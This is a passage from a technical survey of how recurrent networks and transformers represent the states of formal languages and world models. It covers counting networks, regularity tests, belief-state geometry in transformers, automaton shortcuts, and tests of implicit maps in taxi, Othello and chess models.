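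In Bodén and Blair's networks, the current letter multiplies the recurrent weights W, so a and b effectively have separate versions of W. About 150 of their 1,200 networks learned all the strings up to n = 10. About 80% of these counted by alternating, and another 15% by spiralling in towards a fixed point and then out again in the opposite direction. Simple recurrent networks with two hidden units never developed the spiral, probably because they use the same W for both letters. After further training, the alternating networks reached n = 18.9 on average and 29 at best, while the spiralling networks averaged 12.6 and reached 19 at best.

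Networks can extend the same method to other languages. Wiles and colleagues describe a network for aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a language that a machine with a single stack cannot recognize. During the b's, the network counts the a's down while counting the b's up, along two directions with eigenvalues of −1.42 and −0.76 for b. Rodriguez and Wiles (1997), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, report a network that learned a simple palindrome language by keeping track of which symbols it had counted. *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* describes other networks that copy and store their counts.

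Balanced parentheses are harder, because an a can follow a b, and the network then has to resume counting up. Bodén and Blair trained 300 networks on this language from random weights, and none succeeded. When they started from networks that could already count, 6 of 20 alternating networks and 5 of 20 spiralling ones handled all 20 test strings. On 100 further strings, the average number correct was 78 for alternating networks and 52 for spiralling ones.

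### Where precision runs out

If each a multiplies the distance from the fixed point by λ, then n a's reduce a distance of 1 to |λ|ⁿ. A network that can't distinguish distances below ε can therefore count no further than

n = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/|λ|)

For λ = −0.7, the limit is 12 a's when ε is 0.01 and 38 when ε is 0.000001. Each extra decimal digit of precision allows six or seven more a's. Standard 64-bit arithmetic has about 16 digits of precision, so its limit is about 100 a's.

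The trained networks failed well before that, so something other than rounding must have caused the failure. The most likely cause is the mismatch between their two rates, which compounds with every letter. Network 2 in the table has a product of 1.032, so 16 a's and 16 b's leave the state about 1.66 times as far out as it should be. When Wiles and Elman slightly adjusted the recurrent weights of their best network by hand, its limit rose from 21 to 85.

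Such precise weights are hard to find with ordinary training. After two million inputs, four of Wiles and Elman's 20 networks had reached n = 12 and one had reached 18. After three million, none could get past 11. Wiles and colleagues explain that the eigenvalue for a has to be just short of −1 and the one for b just beyond it. A small change in the weights can push an eigenvalue across −1, which turns an attracting point into a repelling one or the reverse. Training was more stable with a method that keeps random weight changes only when they improve predictions, and one network trained this way reached n = 49.

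A full stack needs more precision than a counter does, since it has to store which symbols came in as well as how many. Bodén and Blair describe a code by Siegelmann and Sontag that stores the binary digits s₁, s₂ and so on, with the top of the stack first, in one unit:

z = Σ (2sᵢ + 1)/4ⁱ

To push a digit s onto the stack, the network divides the stack's value z by 4 and adds (2s + 1)/4. To pop it, the network reverses this. A stack of two 0s has the value 1/4 + 1/16, or 0.3125, and a third 0 adds 1/64. Each item uses two binary digits of precision, so a unit with 53 binary digits can hold 26 items. Counting with λ = −0.7 uses only about half a binary digit for each *a*.

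With finite precision, every one of these networks is strictly a finite automaton. Wiles and colleagues point out that about 100 states would be enough to describe the network that reached n = 49. They prefer to describe it by its matched rates of contraction and expansion, because an automaton built for the training strings would have no states for longer ones, and the networks did generalise to longer ones. They compare the errors on long strings to people's trouble with deeply nested sentences, which doesn't show that people lack the grammar. (Elman's network had similar trouble after about three levels.)

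Matched rates do explain the generalisation better, but the numbers don't fully support the comparison with human grammar. Even with unlimited precision, network 2 would not be correct for every n, because the product of its rates isn't exactly 1. In the linear approximation, it would predict that a string with 100 a's ends after about 92 b's. That language is no longer aⁿbⁿ, though no finite automaton could recognise it either.

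### Testing whether a language is regular

We knew the counting networks needed many states because we knew their task. Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, devised a test for networks whose language is unknown. They begin with two regions, one where the network accepts and one where it rejects. If a 0 or a 1 takes some points of a region to one region and the rest to another, they split the region into those two groups of points, and they repeat this until no region needs splitting. They prove that if the splitting stops, the resulting automaton agrees with the network on every string, so the splitting never stops if the language isn't regular.

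On a computer the test always stops, because the continuous state space is replaced with a finite lattice of points. Blair and Pollack therefore ran the test on two lattices, 200 × 200 and 500 × 500. The number of states should stay the same on the finer lattice if the language is regular and grow sharply if it isn't. They trained a network with two hidden units on each of Tomita's seven small sets of examples. The minimal automata in this table include the dead state.

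| Training set | States at 200 × 200 | States at 500 × 500 | Minimal automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tomita 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| Tomita 4, after 200 passes | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| Tomita 4, after 400 passes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Tomita 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| Tomita 6, after 200 passes | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| Tomita 6, after 600 passes | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

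The networks for Tomita 2, 3 and 7 hadn't become regular after 10,000 passes, even though they classified all their training strings correctly. Infinitely many languages fit any finite set of examples, and Blair and Pollack conclude that a language can be simple for a network without being simple for an automaton. They suggest more comprehensive training sets might prevent this.

The network for Tomita 4 became regular between passes 371 and 372. Its weights moved by a total distance of only 0.004, but the largest automaton on the finer lattice shrank from 2,564 states to 4. Two networks with similar weights can therefore have different state structures.

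Blair and Pollack call their results strong evidence rather than proof. For Tomita 5, the number of states fell on the finer lattice, so a coarse lattice can create states that the network doesn't have. The hidden states of that network formed no visible clusters, and only the repeated splitting revealed an automaton. The test is practical only for very small networks, since ten units at 200 points per unit would require about 10²³ lattice points. It also can't distinguish counting from chaos in a network with a growing number of states.

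Even an unfinished automaton can establish facts about a network. For Tomita 2, the second round of splitting showed that the network rejects every string ending in 1. The third showed that it accepts 10 repeated any number of times and rejects every string ending in 110. In theory these statements hold for strings of any length, although no finite automaton describes the whole language the network accepts.

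### Counting in more recent work

Van Rossem and Saxe's 2025 account of how states merge implies that the states after aa and aaa should stay apart, because adding bb completes only the first string. It allows the states after aab and aaabb to merge. However, the theory doesn't predict that the states will line up along a contracting direction, and its experiments used tasks that a finite automaton can do.

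Da Silva and Yovine (2026) derived grammars for nested brackets from a network's yes-or-no answers alone, so the grammars don't show how the network keeps count. It could give the same answers up to some nesting depth by using a contracting count, a stack-like code or a large finite table.

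## Can transformers, which carry no single state from step to step, be read in the same way?

The counting networks had to keep their count in the hidden state, because nothing else carried information from earlier steps. A transformer doesn't have this bottleneck, because it has a separate vector for every position in the text, called the residual stream, and later positions can draw on earlier ones through attention. Attention gives each position a weighted average of information from earlier positions, and a small feedforward network then processes each position separately. Each layer adds its output to the position's vector.

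If two contexts produce the same vectors at their last position, a transformer's later predictions may still differ, unlike a recurrent network's, because the next position can attend to the earlier tokens, where the contexts differ. A transformer carries forward the vectors at all positions. This collection grows with every token, so two different contexts practically never share it.

Because a transformer carries no single state from step to step, Adriaensen and Maene found each next state by adding a symbol to the prefix and running the transformer again. Another approach is to work out what state an ideal predictor would be in after each context, then test whether that state can be inferred from the transformer's activations at the same position.

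### Belief states and their update

A hidden Markov model is a source of tokens with a set of states and fixed probabilities for moving between them. It emits a token at each move. The states are called "hidden" because an observer sees only the tokens; the term is unrelated to a network's hidden units. A belief state is the probability distribution over the source's states, given the tokens so far.

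Let η(i) be the probability that the source is in state i, and let Tₓ(i, j) be the probability that a source in state i emits token x and moves to state j. When x arrives, the probability that the source emitted x and is now in state j is the sum of η(i)Tₓ(i, j) over all i. Bayes' rule divides this by the total probability of x:

η′(j) = Σᵢ η(i)Tₓ(i, j) / Σᵢₖ η(i)Tₓ(i, k)

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A source emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. Its three states are Zero, One and Random, named after what it emits next. An observer who starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle gives each state a probability of 1/3.

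Suppose the first digit is 1. The source can't have been in Zero. If it was in One, it was certain to emit a 1 and move to Random, which contributes 1/3. If it was in Random, it had a 1/2 chance of emitting a 1 and then moved to Zero, which contributes 1/6. Dividing by the total of 1/2 gives probabilities of 2/3 for Random and 1/3 for Zero.

Now a 0 arrives. If the source was in Zero, it moves to One, giving One a weight of 1/3 × 1. If it was in Random, it moves to Zero, giving Zero a weight of 2/3 × 1/2. The weights are equal, so the new belief is half Zero and half One.

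| Digits so far | Zero | One | Random | Chance that the next digit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

After either 10 or 01, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after that must be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. A predictor that merged the two beliefs would make a mistake one step later, much like the three-unit networks that merged nodes 1 and 3 of the Reber grammar.

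*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state more generally, without mentioning a source, as any summary of the history that predicts the whole future as well as the full history does. This is the probabilistic counterpart of equivalent states, since two histories with the same belief state have the same probability for every continuation. But a source with only three states can have infinitely many belief states, so predicting it perfectly can take far more states than generating it.

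### The Mess3 experiment

Shai and colleagues' main source, Mess3, is of this kind. It has three states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter of its new state with probability 0.85 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

If the first letter is A, the belief in state A rises from 0.33 to 0.85. A second A raises it to 0.97. If the second letter is B instead, the belief becomes 0.36 for A, 0.59 for B and 0.05 for C.

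We can draw any belief about three states as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. The update for a letter maps the whole triangle onto a smaller one shifted towards that letter's corner, and the next letter's update does the same to the result. The possible beliefs therefore form a fractal of triangles within triangles.

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer to predict the next letter in strings from Mess3, with a context of up to ten letters. It never received the source's states or the beliefs. They then ran it on all possible inputs and recorded the residual stream, a vector a of 64 numbers, at every position. For each context they also calculated the correct belief b, and they used linear regression to find the W and c that make

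b ≈ Wa + c

as accurate as possible. When they plotted the fitted values, the fractal appeared in close detail. The regression has 195 adjustable numbers and there are 88,572 contexts of up to ten letters, so it could hardly have drawn the pattern by itself.

The fractal emerged gradually during training, and the error of the fit fell as the transformer's predictions improved. In one control, a regression fitted to only 20% of the inputs worked almost as well on the other 80%. In another, shuffling the beliefs among the contexts made the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

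However, the Mess3 result is less surprising than it looks, because anyone who knows the correct next-letter probabilities can work out the belief. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state A, and the same holds for the other letters. A network that predicts well must therefore contain the belief in some form, and the regression shows that this form is linear.

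### Different beliefs with the same prediction

A second source is a better test of whether a transformer represents more than its prediction of the next digit. The source emits two random binary digits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they are the same. It has five states and 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next digit.

Shai and colleagues compared distances between pairs of belief states with distances between their representations in the transformer. The two agreed closely, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. Distances between next-digit probabilities matched the distances between representations much less well, with an R² of 0.31. The transformer therefore represented belief states differently even when they led to the same prediction.

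Shai and colleagues could not recover the beliefs well from any single layer, including the last, and had to join the activations of all the layers into one long vector. This makes sense for a transformer, because the last layer only has to produce the next prediction, while later positions can use information from the earlier layers. An analyst who looked only at the last layer would have concluded that the transformer discards the distinctions between beliefs.

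The joined vector also makes a good fit easier to get, because it has at least 256 numbers and there are at most 2,046 contexts of up to ten binary digits. The paper describes the shuffled and held-out controls for Mess3, where they were less necessary.

### What the method assumes

The regression fits the correct belief for every context, which the analyst can compute only if the source is known. Michalenko and colleagues' decoders had a similar limitation because they needed the minimal automaton. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same strings, but Shai and colleagues expect a transformer to represent beliefs about the states of a minimal one.

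A failed regression wouldn't prove that the beliefs are missing, either. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the two-digit source perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

They also didn't change the activations to see whether the predictions would change accordingly, and they acknowledge that they didn't test whether the network contains a circuit for Bayesian updating. A successful regression shows that the beliefs are available in the activations at each position, but not how they got there.

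The number of hidden states is a further problem. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) points out that a hidden Markov model can in principle describe any source of text if it may have infinitely many states. But beliefs about so many states wouldn't fit in any residual stream, so a language model would have to compress them.

A transformer could compress its belief about the source by keeping a separate belief about each part. If a text mixes ten independent sources with three states each, a joint belief has 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions, while ten separate beliefs need only 20 in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found separate beliefs in transformers trained on several hidden Markov models at once. The belief about each model had its own part of the residual stream, nearly perpendicular to the others. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends this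 to sources that influence one another and reports that the separate beliefs have causal effects in the network. Its further claim that trained networks generally settle on the smaller number of dimensions is a hypothesis.

### How attention constrains the update

Each Bayesian update starts from the result of the previous one. An attention layer computes all positions at once, so at each position it can't use its own result from the previous position. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines what a single layer does instead.

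Attention can add up contributions from earlier tokens. The closest it can come to the belief about the source's state sₜ is then

P(sₜ) + Σᵣ [P(sₜ | xᵣ) − P(sₜ)]

where the sum runs over all positions r up to t. Each token xᵣ shifts the starting probabilities by the amount it would justify if it were the only token the observer had seen. In Mess3, if m is the probability of moving to each of the other states, a token's contribution shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3m with every step into the past.

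For m = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, and the trained transformer's attention weights fell with distance at about this rate, regardless of the letters. The activations after the attention layer formed a different fractal from that of the correct beliefs. This fractal closely matched the sum above when the probability of emitting a state's own letter was between 0.2 and 0.6, and the match gradually worsened outside that range. The feedforward network then transformed this intermediate fractal into the correct one.

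The bending is necessary because the sum counts each A as if the others weren't there. Suppose m is 0.15 and each state emits its own letter with probability 0.6. After AA, the correct belief in state A is 0.73 and the sum gives 0.75. After a long run of As, the correct belief levels off at 0.82, but the sum rises to 0.93.

If m is above 1/3, the factor 1 − 3m is negative. The source then tends to leave its state, so an A one step back is evidence against state A and an A two steps back is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so Piotrowski and colleagues predicted that such a source would require two attention heads, one for each sign. A transformer with one head formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry and made worse predictions, and a second head fixed both problems.

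So this transformer computes the correct belief after ten letters without first computing the belief after nine. It has to look back over the letters each time, but usually not very far. *Transformers as Multi-task Learners* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions about the source, a belief based only on recent tokens is close to one based on the whole history.

### Tests closer to natural language

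None of these sources resembles English. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) used language models trained on ordinary text, without further training, but gave them sequences of numbers. The models' estimates of the distribution that generated the numbers lay along curved surfaces in activation space, which a linear regression captures only locally. The paper leaves open the question of natural language, partly because it is hard to say which quantities a model should be estimating there.

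Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by adding a known source to ordinary-looking text. While one language model wrote the text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at every token. A hidden Markov model with eight states in a ring determined the direction, staying in the same state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moving to a neighbour. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer on about 100 million tokens of this text, without giving it access to the first model. Jerpelea knew both the ring and the first model's probabilities, and so could calculate the correct beliefs exactly.

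A linear probe recovered these beliefs from the smaller transformer with an R² of 0.49. It picked the right state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. But a control transformer, trained on text in which the source jumped to any of the other seven states at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the fit therefore comes from identifying which direction is active in the recent text, and only the remaining 0.08 can come from having learned the transitions. Before the first jump in each document, where the ring doesn't help, the two transformers did equally well.

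The average activations for the eight states did differ between the two transformers. In the one trained on the ring, the averages partly followed a circle, which accounted for 38% of their variance, and the true order of the states fitted better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In the control, the true order did not stand out from the others. Jerpelea notes that this evidence is correlational and that the source was still artificial.

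*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) is the most direct search for belief representations in a model of natural language. Levinson searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activity fills a triangle or a similar shape with more corners, as beliefs about a few states would, and chose 13 groups. If such a shape represents a belief, its coordinates should predict the next token better than any single feature does. This held for five of the 13 groups, either near the corners or in the interior, and for none of three random groups.

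There are only three comparison groups. If the five passes had fallen at random among the 16 groups, all five would have gone to the real groups about 29% of the time.

One of the five also responded to intervention. Its corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third person, and pushing the activations towards a corner often changed the text to match. It scored 0.419 on this test, but one of the random groups scored 0.358. Its coordinates predicted better than single features near the corners but worse in the interior, where a belief would be divided between several states. That makes it look more like a set of labels than a probability distribution. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and notes that nobody has data that give the correct belief for such properties of natural text.

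### Shortcuts to an automaton's state

Even when simulating a finite automaton, which involves no probabilities, a transformer need not perform the transitions one by one. Doing so would take a layer for every step, and a typical transformer has far fewer layers than its input has tokens. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a solution that gives the automaton's correct state after each of T inputs, with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

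Each input symbol acts as a function from states to states. In the odd-even automaton, a 1 swaps Even and Odd, and a 0 keeps the state as it is. Two neighbouring functions can be combined before anyone knows which state they will apply to. For the string 10110110, this takes three layers:

| Layer | Functions computed |
|---|---|
| Input | swap, keep, swap, swap, keep, swap, swap, keep |
| 1 | swap, keep, swap, swap |
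| 2 | swap, keep |
| 3 | swap |

The whole string amounts to one swap, so it takes the automaton from Even to Odd. Ten layers are enough for 1,000 digits. Liu and colleagues prove that every finite automaton has a solution of this kind.

A transformer can tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even with still fewer layers. A single attention layer that attends equally to all eight positions computes the average digit, 5/8. The feedforward network multiplies this by the length to get the number of 1s, five, and outputs "odd". The intermediate value is a count, which the automaton doesn't have.

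For a large class of automata, the number of layers need not depend on the length of the input. The construction breaks the automaton into a chain of simple counters and memory cells, each of which can use the results of the earlier ones. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) has a similar proof, in which each block of layers computes one simple machine in such a chain. The exceptions include automata that can put five objects into every possible order. These probably need more layers as the input gets longer, though this depends on an unproved conjecture about computation.

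Liu and colleagues proved that shortcuts exist, and they also tested whether training finds them. They trained transformers with up to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs got more than 99% of states right. These networks have too few layers to have made 100 transitions in sequence. Some attention patterns matched the shortcuts in the proofs, but Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks found the same ones.

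The odd-even transformers' errors suggest that they were counting the 1s. After 100 random digits, the number of 1s is between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time, so a network that learns a separate answer for each count gets few training examples with a count of 80. Accuracy was lower for counts that were rare in training. It also fell when the share of 1s in the test strings moved away from one half, and fell sharply on longer strings. LSTMs made no mistakes in any of these tests.

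Liu and colleagues also trained transformers to work step by step by having them write out each intermediate state and pay more attention to recent tokens. These transformers were as reliable as the LSTMs on unfamiliar counts and lengths.

### How language models track permutations

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, looked inside the networks to find out which method they use. The networks had to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 rearrangements. With five objects, this is one of the hardest tasks of its kind, because simulating any finite automaton can be translated into it. Most of the models were versions of Pythia, a language model trained on ordinary text, that the researchers trained further on this task. They also used GPT-2 models and models with no earlier training.

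Different methods would produce different probe results. If a model made one transition per layer, a probe at layer 6 would find the correct order at only about six of the 100 positions. If it combined neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, as in the table above, that number would double with each layer, reaching about 64 at layer 6.

The second test was an intervention in which Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations at one layer for the first few positions. If this brings back the original answer, the restored positions still held the information the model needed. If the model combines rearrangements in pairs, that information moves twice as far along the sequence at each layer as at the one before, so the experimenter has to restore longer stretches at later layers.

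Both tests suggested pairwise combination. The share of positions with a decodable order rose roughly exponentially from layer to layer, and the interventions showed a matching pattern. Li and colleagues found no evidence of step-by-step simulation. They caution that a model could pass both tests while using a somewhat different method.

Some models first worked out whether the overall rearrangement was odd or even, meaning whether it takes an odd or even number of two-object swaps. This rules out half of the possible orders. They did this in their early layers, probably by counting the odd rearrangements in the sequence, and then found the exact order by combining pairs. These models generally did worse on long sequences than the models that only combined pairs. Beyond a certain length, they began to get the order wrong but still got odd or even right.

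Which method a model learned could depend on the order of the training data alone. Pythia models first trained on text tended to use pairs alone, while those without that training tended to use the two-stage method. GPT-2 models split about equally between the two methods, with or without earlier training on text. A model first trained to report only odd or even then learned the two-stage method. Models with different methods can therefore give the same correct answers. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use either method to follow events in ordinary text.

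Behavioural tests can't settle this question. Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track changing situations, especially when they wrote out their reasoning, while older models often failed after several steps. Written reasoning changes the problem, because a model that writes down each state can read it back before working out the next.

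### Correct states without the transitions

If a probe correctly reads Even or Odd at every position of a transformer, the decoded states will follow the automaton's table, changing at every 1 and staying the same at every 0. The transformer would then get a perfect score for transitional accuracy, the measure that Michalenko and colleagues used for recurrent networks.

A recurrent network computes each hidden state from the previous one, so a perfect score also shows how the network gets from state to state. A transformer can get the same score without computing any state from the one before. In the three-layer solution for 10110110, the transformer computes its answer at the eighth position by combining a summary of the first four digits with a summary of the last four. It does not use its answer at the seventh position, which is also Odd. If an experimenter changed that seventh answer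 to Even, an automaton would answer Even after the final 0, but the transformer would still answer Odd.

The automaton's table then correctly describes how the decoded states are related, but not what produces them. A state of the automaton is defined by which state follows it for each input. The decoded state at a position doesn't play this role, since changing it doesn't necessarily change anything that comes later.

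Recurrent networks and transformers differ in how their errors affect later answers. If a recurrent network wrongly switches from Odd to Even, every later answer will be wrong until it makes another such error. A transformer that counts the 1s may give a wrong answer at an unfamiliar count and be right again at the next familiar one. It may therefore answer Even both before and after a 1, which the automaton cannot do from any state.

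## Does correct prediction show that the network has the right states?

A network can predict a legal next step almost every time and still treat two different situations as one, or one situation as two. The networks that merged nodes 1 and 3 of the Reber grammar made the first mistake. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example. Two players drop disks into a grid with seven columns and 1,000 rows until it is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. A program that picks a column at random, with no information about the grid, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

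Vafa and colleagues also prove that a network has the whole language right if, after every sequence, it allows all the legal next steps and no others. But a network whose predictions are nearly always right can still be far from having the whole language right.

### Two tests on a four-junction map

Their two tests are based on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. In the compression test, two prefixes lead to the same true state, so the network should allow the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, two prefixes lead to different states, so at least one continuation is legal after only one of them, and the network should allow that continuation only after that prefix.

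Here is an invented map in which three two-way streets join four junctions in the shape of a U:

| Junction | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| A (top left) | south to C |
| B (top right) | south to D |
| C (bottom left) | north to A, east to D |
| D (bottom right) | north to B, west to C |

Suppose that a network's predictions depend only on the taxi's latest move:

| Latest move | Predicted next move |
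|---|---|
| north | south 1 |
| east | north 1/2, west 1/2 |
| west | north 1/2, east 1/2 |
| south | north 1/2, east 1/4, west 1/4 |

After a move south, the taxi may be at C or D. North is legal at both, so the network's first choice is legal after every move.

In the compression test, the taxi starts at C. It returns to C whether it goes north then south or east then west, so the same continuations are legal after either route. But the network gives west a probability of 1/4 after north then south and 0 after east then west, so it fails the test.

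We can apply the distinction test to the prefixes north, which leads from C to A, and east-north, which leads from C to B. South is the only legal next move after either prefix, so we have to look two moves ahead. South-east is legal from A but not from B, because D has no street to the east. The network gives south-east a probability of 1/4 after each prefix, so it fails this test too.

Vafa and colleagues score the distinction test by recall and precision. Recall is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also allows after the first prefix but not the second. Precision is the share of the network's distinguishing continuations that are correct. In the compression test, no continuation should distinguish the prefixes, so a pair scores 1 if the network has none that do and 0 otherwise.

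A trained network gives every move at least a tiny probability, so these scores need a threshold. Vafa and colleagues count a continuation as allowed if each of its steps has a probability above 0.01. For the compression score, they sample 30 complete continuations after one prefix and check them after the other, and the pair fails if any step falls below the threshold.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

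Vafa and colleagues built a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained transformers to predict a taxi's next turn from its origin, destination and earlier turns. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. A state is a pair of current intersection and destination, so there are about 21 million states.

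| Training routes | First choice legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest with traffic | about 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The first network found the shortest route 97% of the time for pairs of places that were not in its training data. But when two different routes led to the same state, it nearly always failed to treat them alike. The network trained on random walks would have scored 100% on this test, called compression, if the test had looked only one step ahead.

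The first two networks scored low partly because of their training data. A legal turn that wastes time rarely or never appears in a shortest route, so a network that gives it a probability below 0.01 has learned its data well, but this lowers its recall. The test prefixes also came from random walks, which seldom follow a shortest route. The third network had neither disadvantage, so I find its score of 0.50 the most informative.

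### The reconstructed map and the detours

Vafa and colleagues used the networks to generate 6,400 routes between randomly chosen places, then mapped the streets those routes implied. Their algorithm drew the true street where a move was legal and added a new one where it was illegal. Each new street led to whichever nearby intersection let the rest of the route continue longest. The map for the random-walk network had streets labelled northwest that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers.

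As a control, the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map drawn from the network's routes, and they concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true street map". The control shows that the network's errors are not random. But the algorithm that draws the map attributes every error to a wrong street, and a network that represented the streets correctly but sometimes got the taxi's location wrong would also make errors that aren't random.

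In another experiment, they forced the taxi off its route. At each move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with the legal move it had ranked lowest. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of moves | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
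| Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The shortest routes average about 38 moves, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of routes would include one. About a third of routes failed, which suggests that the first network hardly ever recovered from even one detour.

### Othello and logic puzzles

In the board game Othello, different orders of moves can lead to the same board. Vafa and colleagues tested two networks that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained on lists of moves. They measured whether each network treats move sequences that lead to the same board alike (compression) and how well it tells different boards apart (distinction recall). The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and 0.27 on distinction recall, while the one trained on synthetic games scored 0.98 and 1.00. When random legal moves replaced 10% of each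 network's moves, the championship network completed 5% of games legally and the synthetic network completed 97%.

The logic puzzles went to large language models of the time. Three people sit in three seats, and statements such as "A is sitting in seat 1" rule out some arrangements. A state is the set of arrangements that remain possible. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose statements fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. (The paper's text puts every model's compression at 40% or less, but its table gives Qwen 1.5 110B 0.53.)

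A model could get these compression scores without badly misrepresenting the puzzle. Each test compared a model's answers on five further statements after two different prompts. If each answer had an independent 16% chance of being wrong, all five pairs would match in only about 21% of tests. So GPT-4's score could come from scattered reasoning mistakes rather than from a failure to recognise equivalent sets of statements.

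### Sampled continuations and the threshold

A compression score is an upper bound because only a sample of continuations can be checked, and it falls as the sample grows. For the shortest-route network, it was 0.14 with 10 samples and 0.10 with 30. In the four-junction example, the result also depends on which prefix the continuations are sampled from. Sampling after north-south soon produces a continuation that starts with west, which reveals the failure, but sampling after east-west never reveals it because north-south allows every continuation that east-west allows.

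The test is also very strict on long routes. If each of the 30 continuations has 50 moves, all 1,500 moves have to pass. If each move independently had a 1 in 2,000 chance of falling below the threshold, only 47% of pairs would pass, which is about what the random-walk network scored.

The threshold itself has a large effect. A legal move with a probability of 0.011 after one prefix and 0.009 after the other makes a pair fail, although the predictions hardly differ. Vafa and colleagues repeated their tests on the random-walk network with other thresholds:

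| Threshold | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

With a very low threshold, the network allows almost everything, so it passes the compression test and can't distinguish states. Vafa and colleagues argue that their conclusion is stable because no threshold gives a good result on every score. That is true of the two shortest-route networks, whose distinction recall never rose above 0.34. But the random-walk network scores 0.79 and 0.97 at a threshold of 0.0001, which doesn't look "very far" from the true map.

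Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, object that the threshold is ad hoc and avoid it by looking only at the move a network chooses. They trained 24 transformers on chess games and searched for legal games in which the network replies with an illegal move. The most effective attacker always played the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. It got one network, trained on ten million random games, to make an illegal move in 97.2% of games. When the opponent instead played the legal moves that the network rated most probable, the same network made an illegal move in 17.2% of games.

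The search found at least one illegal move by each of the 24 networks, and this result doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. But the search doesn't show which boards a network confuses, and it can't detect when a network needlessly distinguishes between two move sequences that lead to the same board.

### A look inside the taxi network

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) is the main reply to the taxi results. They averaged the random-walk network's internal vectors for each intersection and used the averages to identify the taxi's position on new rides. For 99.6% of intersections, the identification was correct at least 90% of the time. They also replaced the vector for one intersection with the vector for another next to the goal. In 93% of 200 cases, the network then output the move that leads to the goal from the new position, which it never did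 without the replacement.

Beckmann and colleagues then examined 146 pairs of prefixes from the compression test. The vectors identified the correct shared intersection after both prefixes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. The failures arose during the continuations. To confirm this, they kept pairs of 12-move prefixes fixed and varied only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away and 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away.

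Their explanation is that the vectors for more than 4,500 intersections overlap. When the taxi has made many moves and is still far from its goal, the signal for the true intersection becomes weak, and the vector for a wrong one can dominate. Such rides hardly ever occur in the training data because random walks tend to end near where they began. Training rides started about nine moves from the goal, while the pairs of places used for the reconstructed map were typically 32 moves apart.

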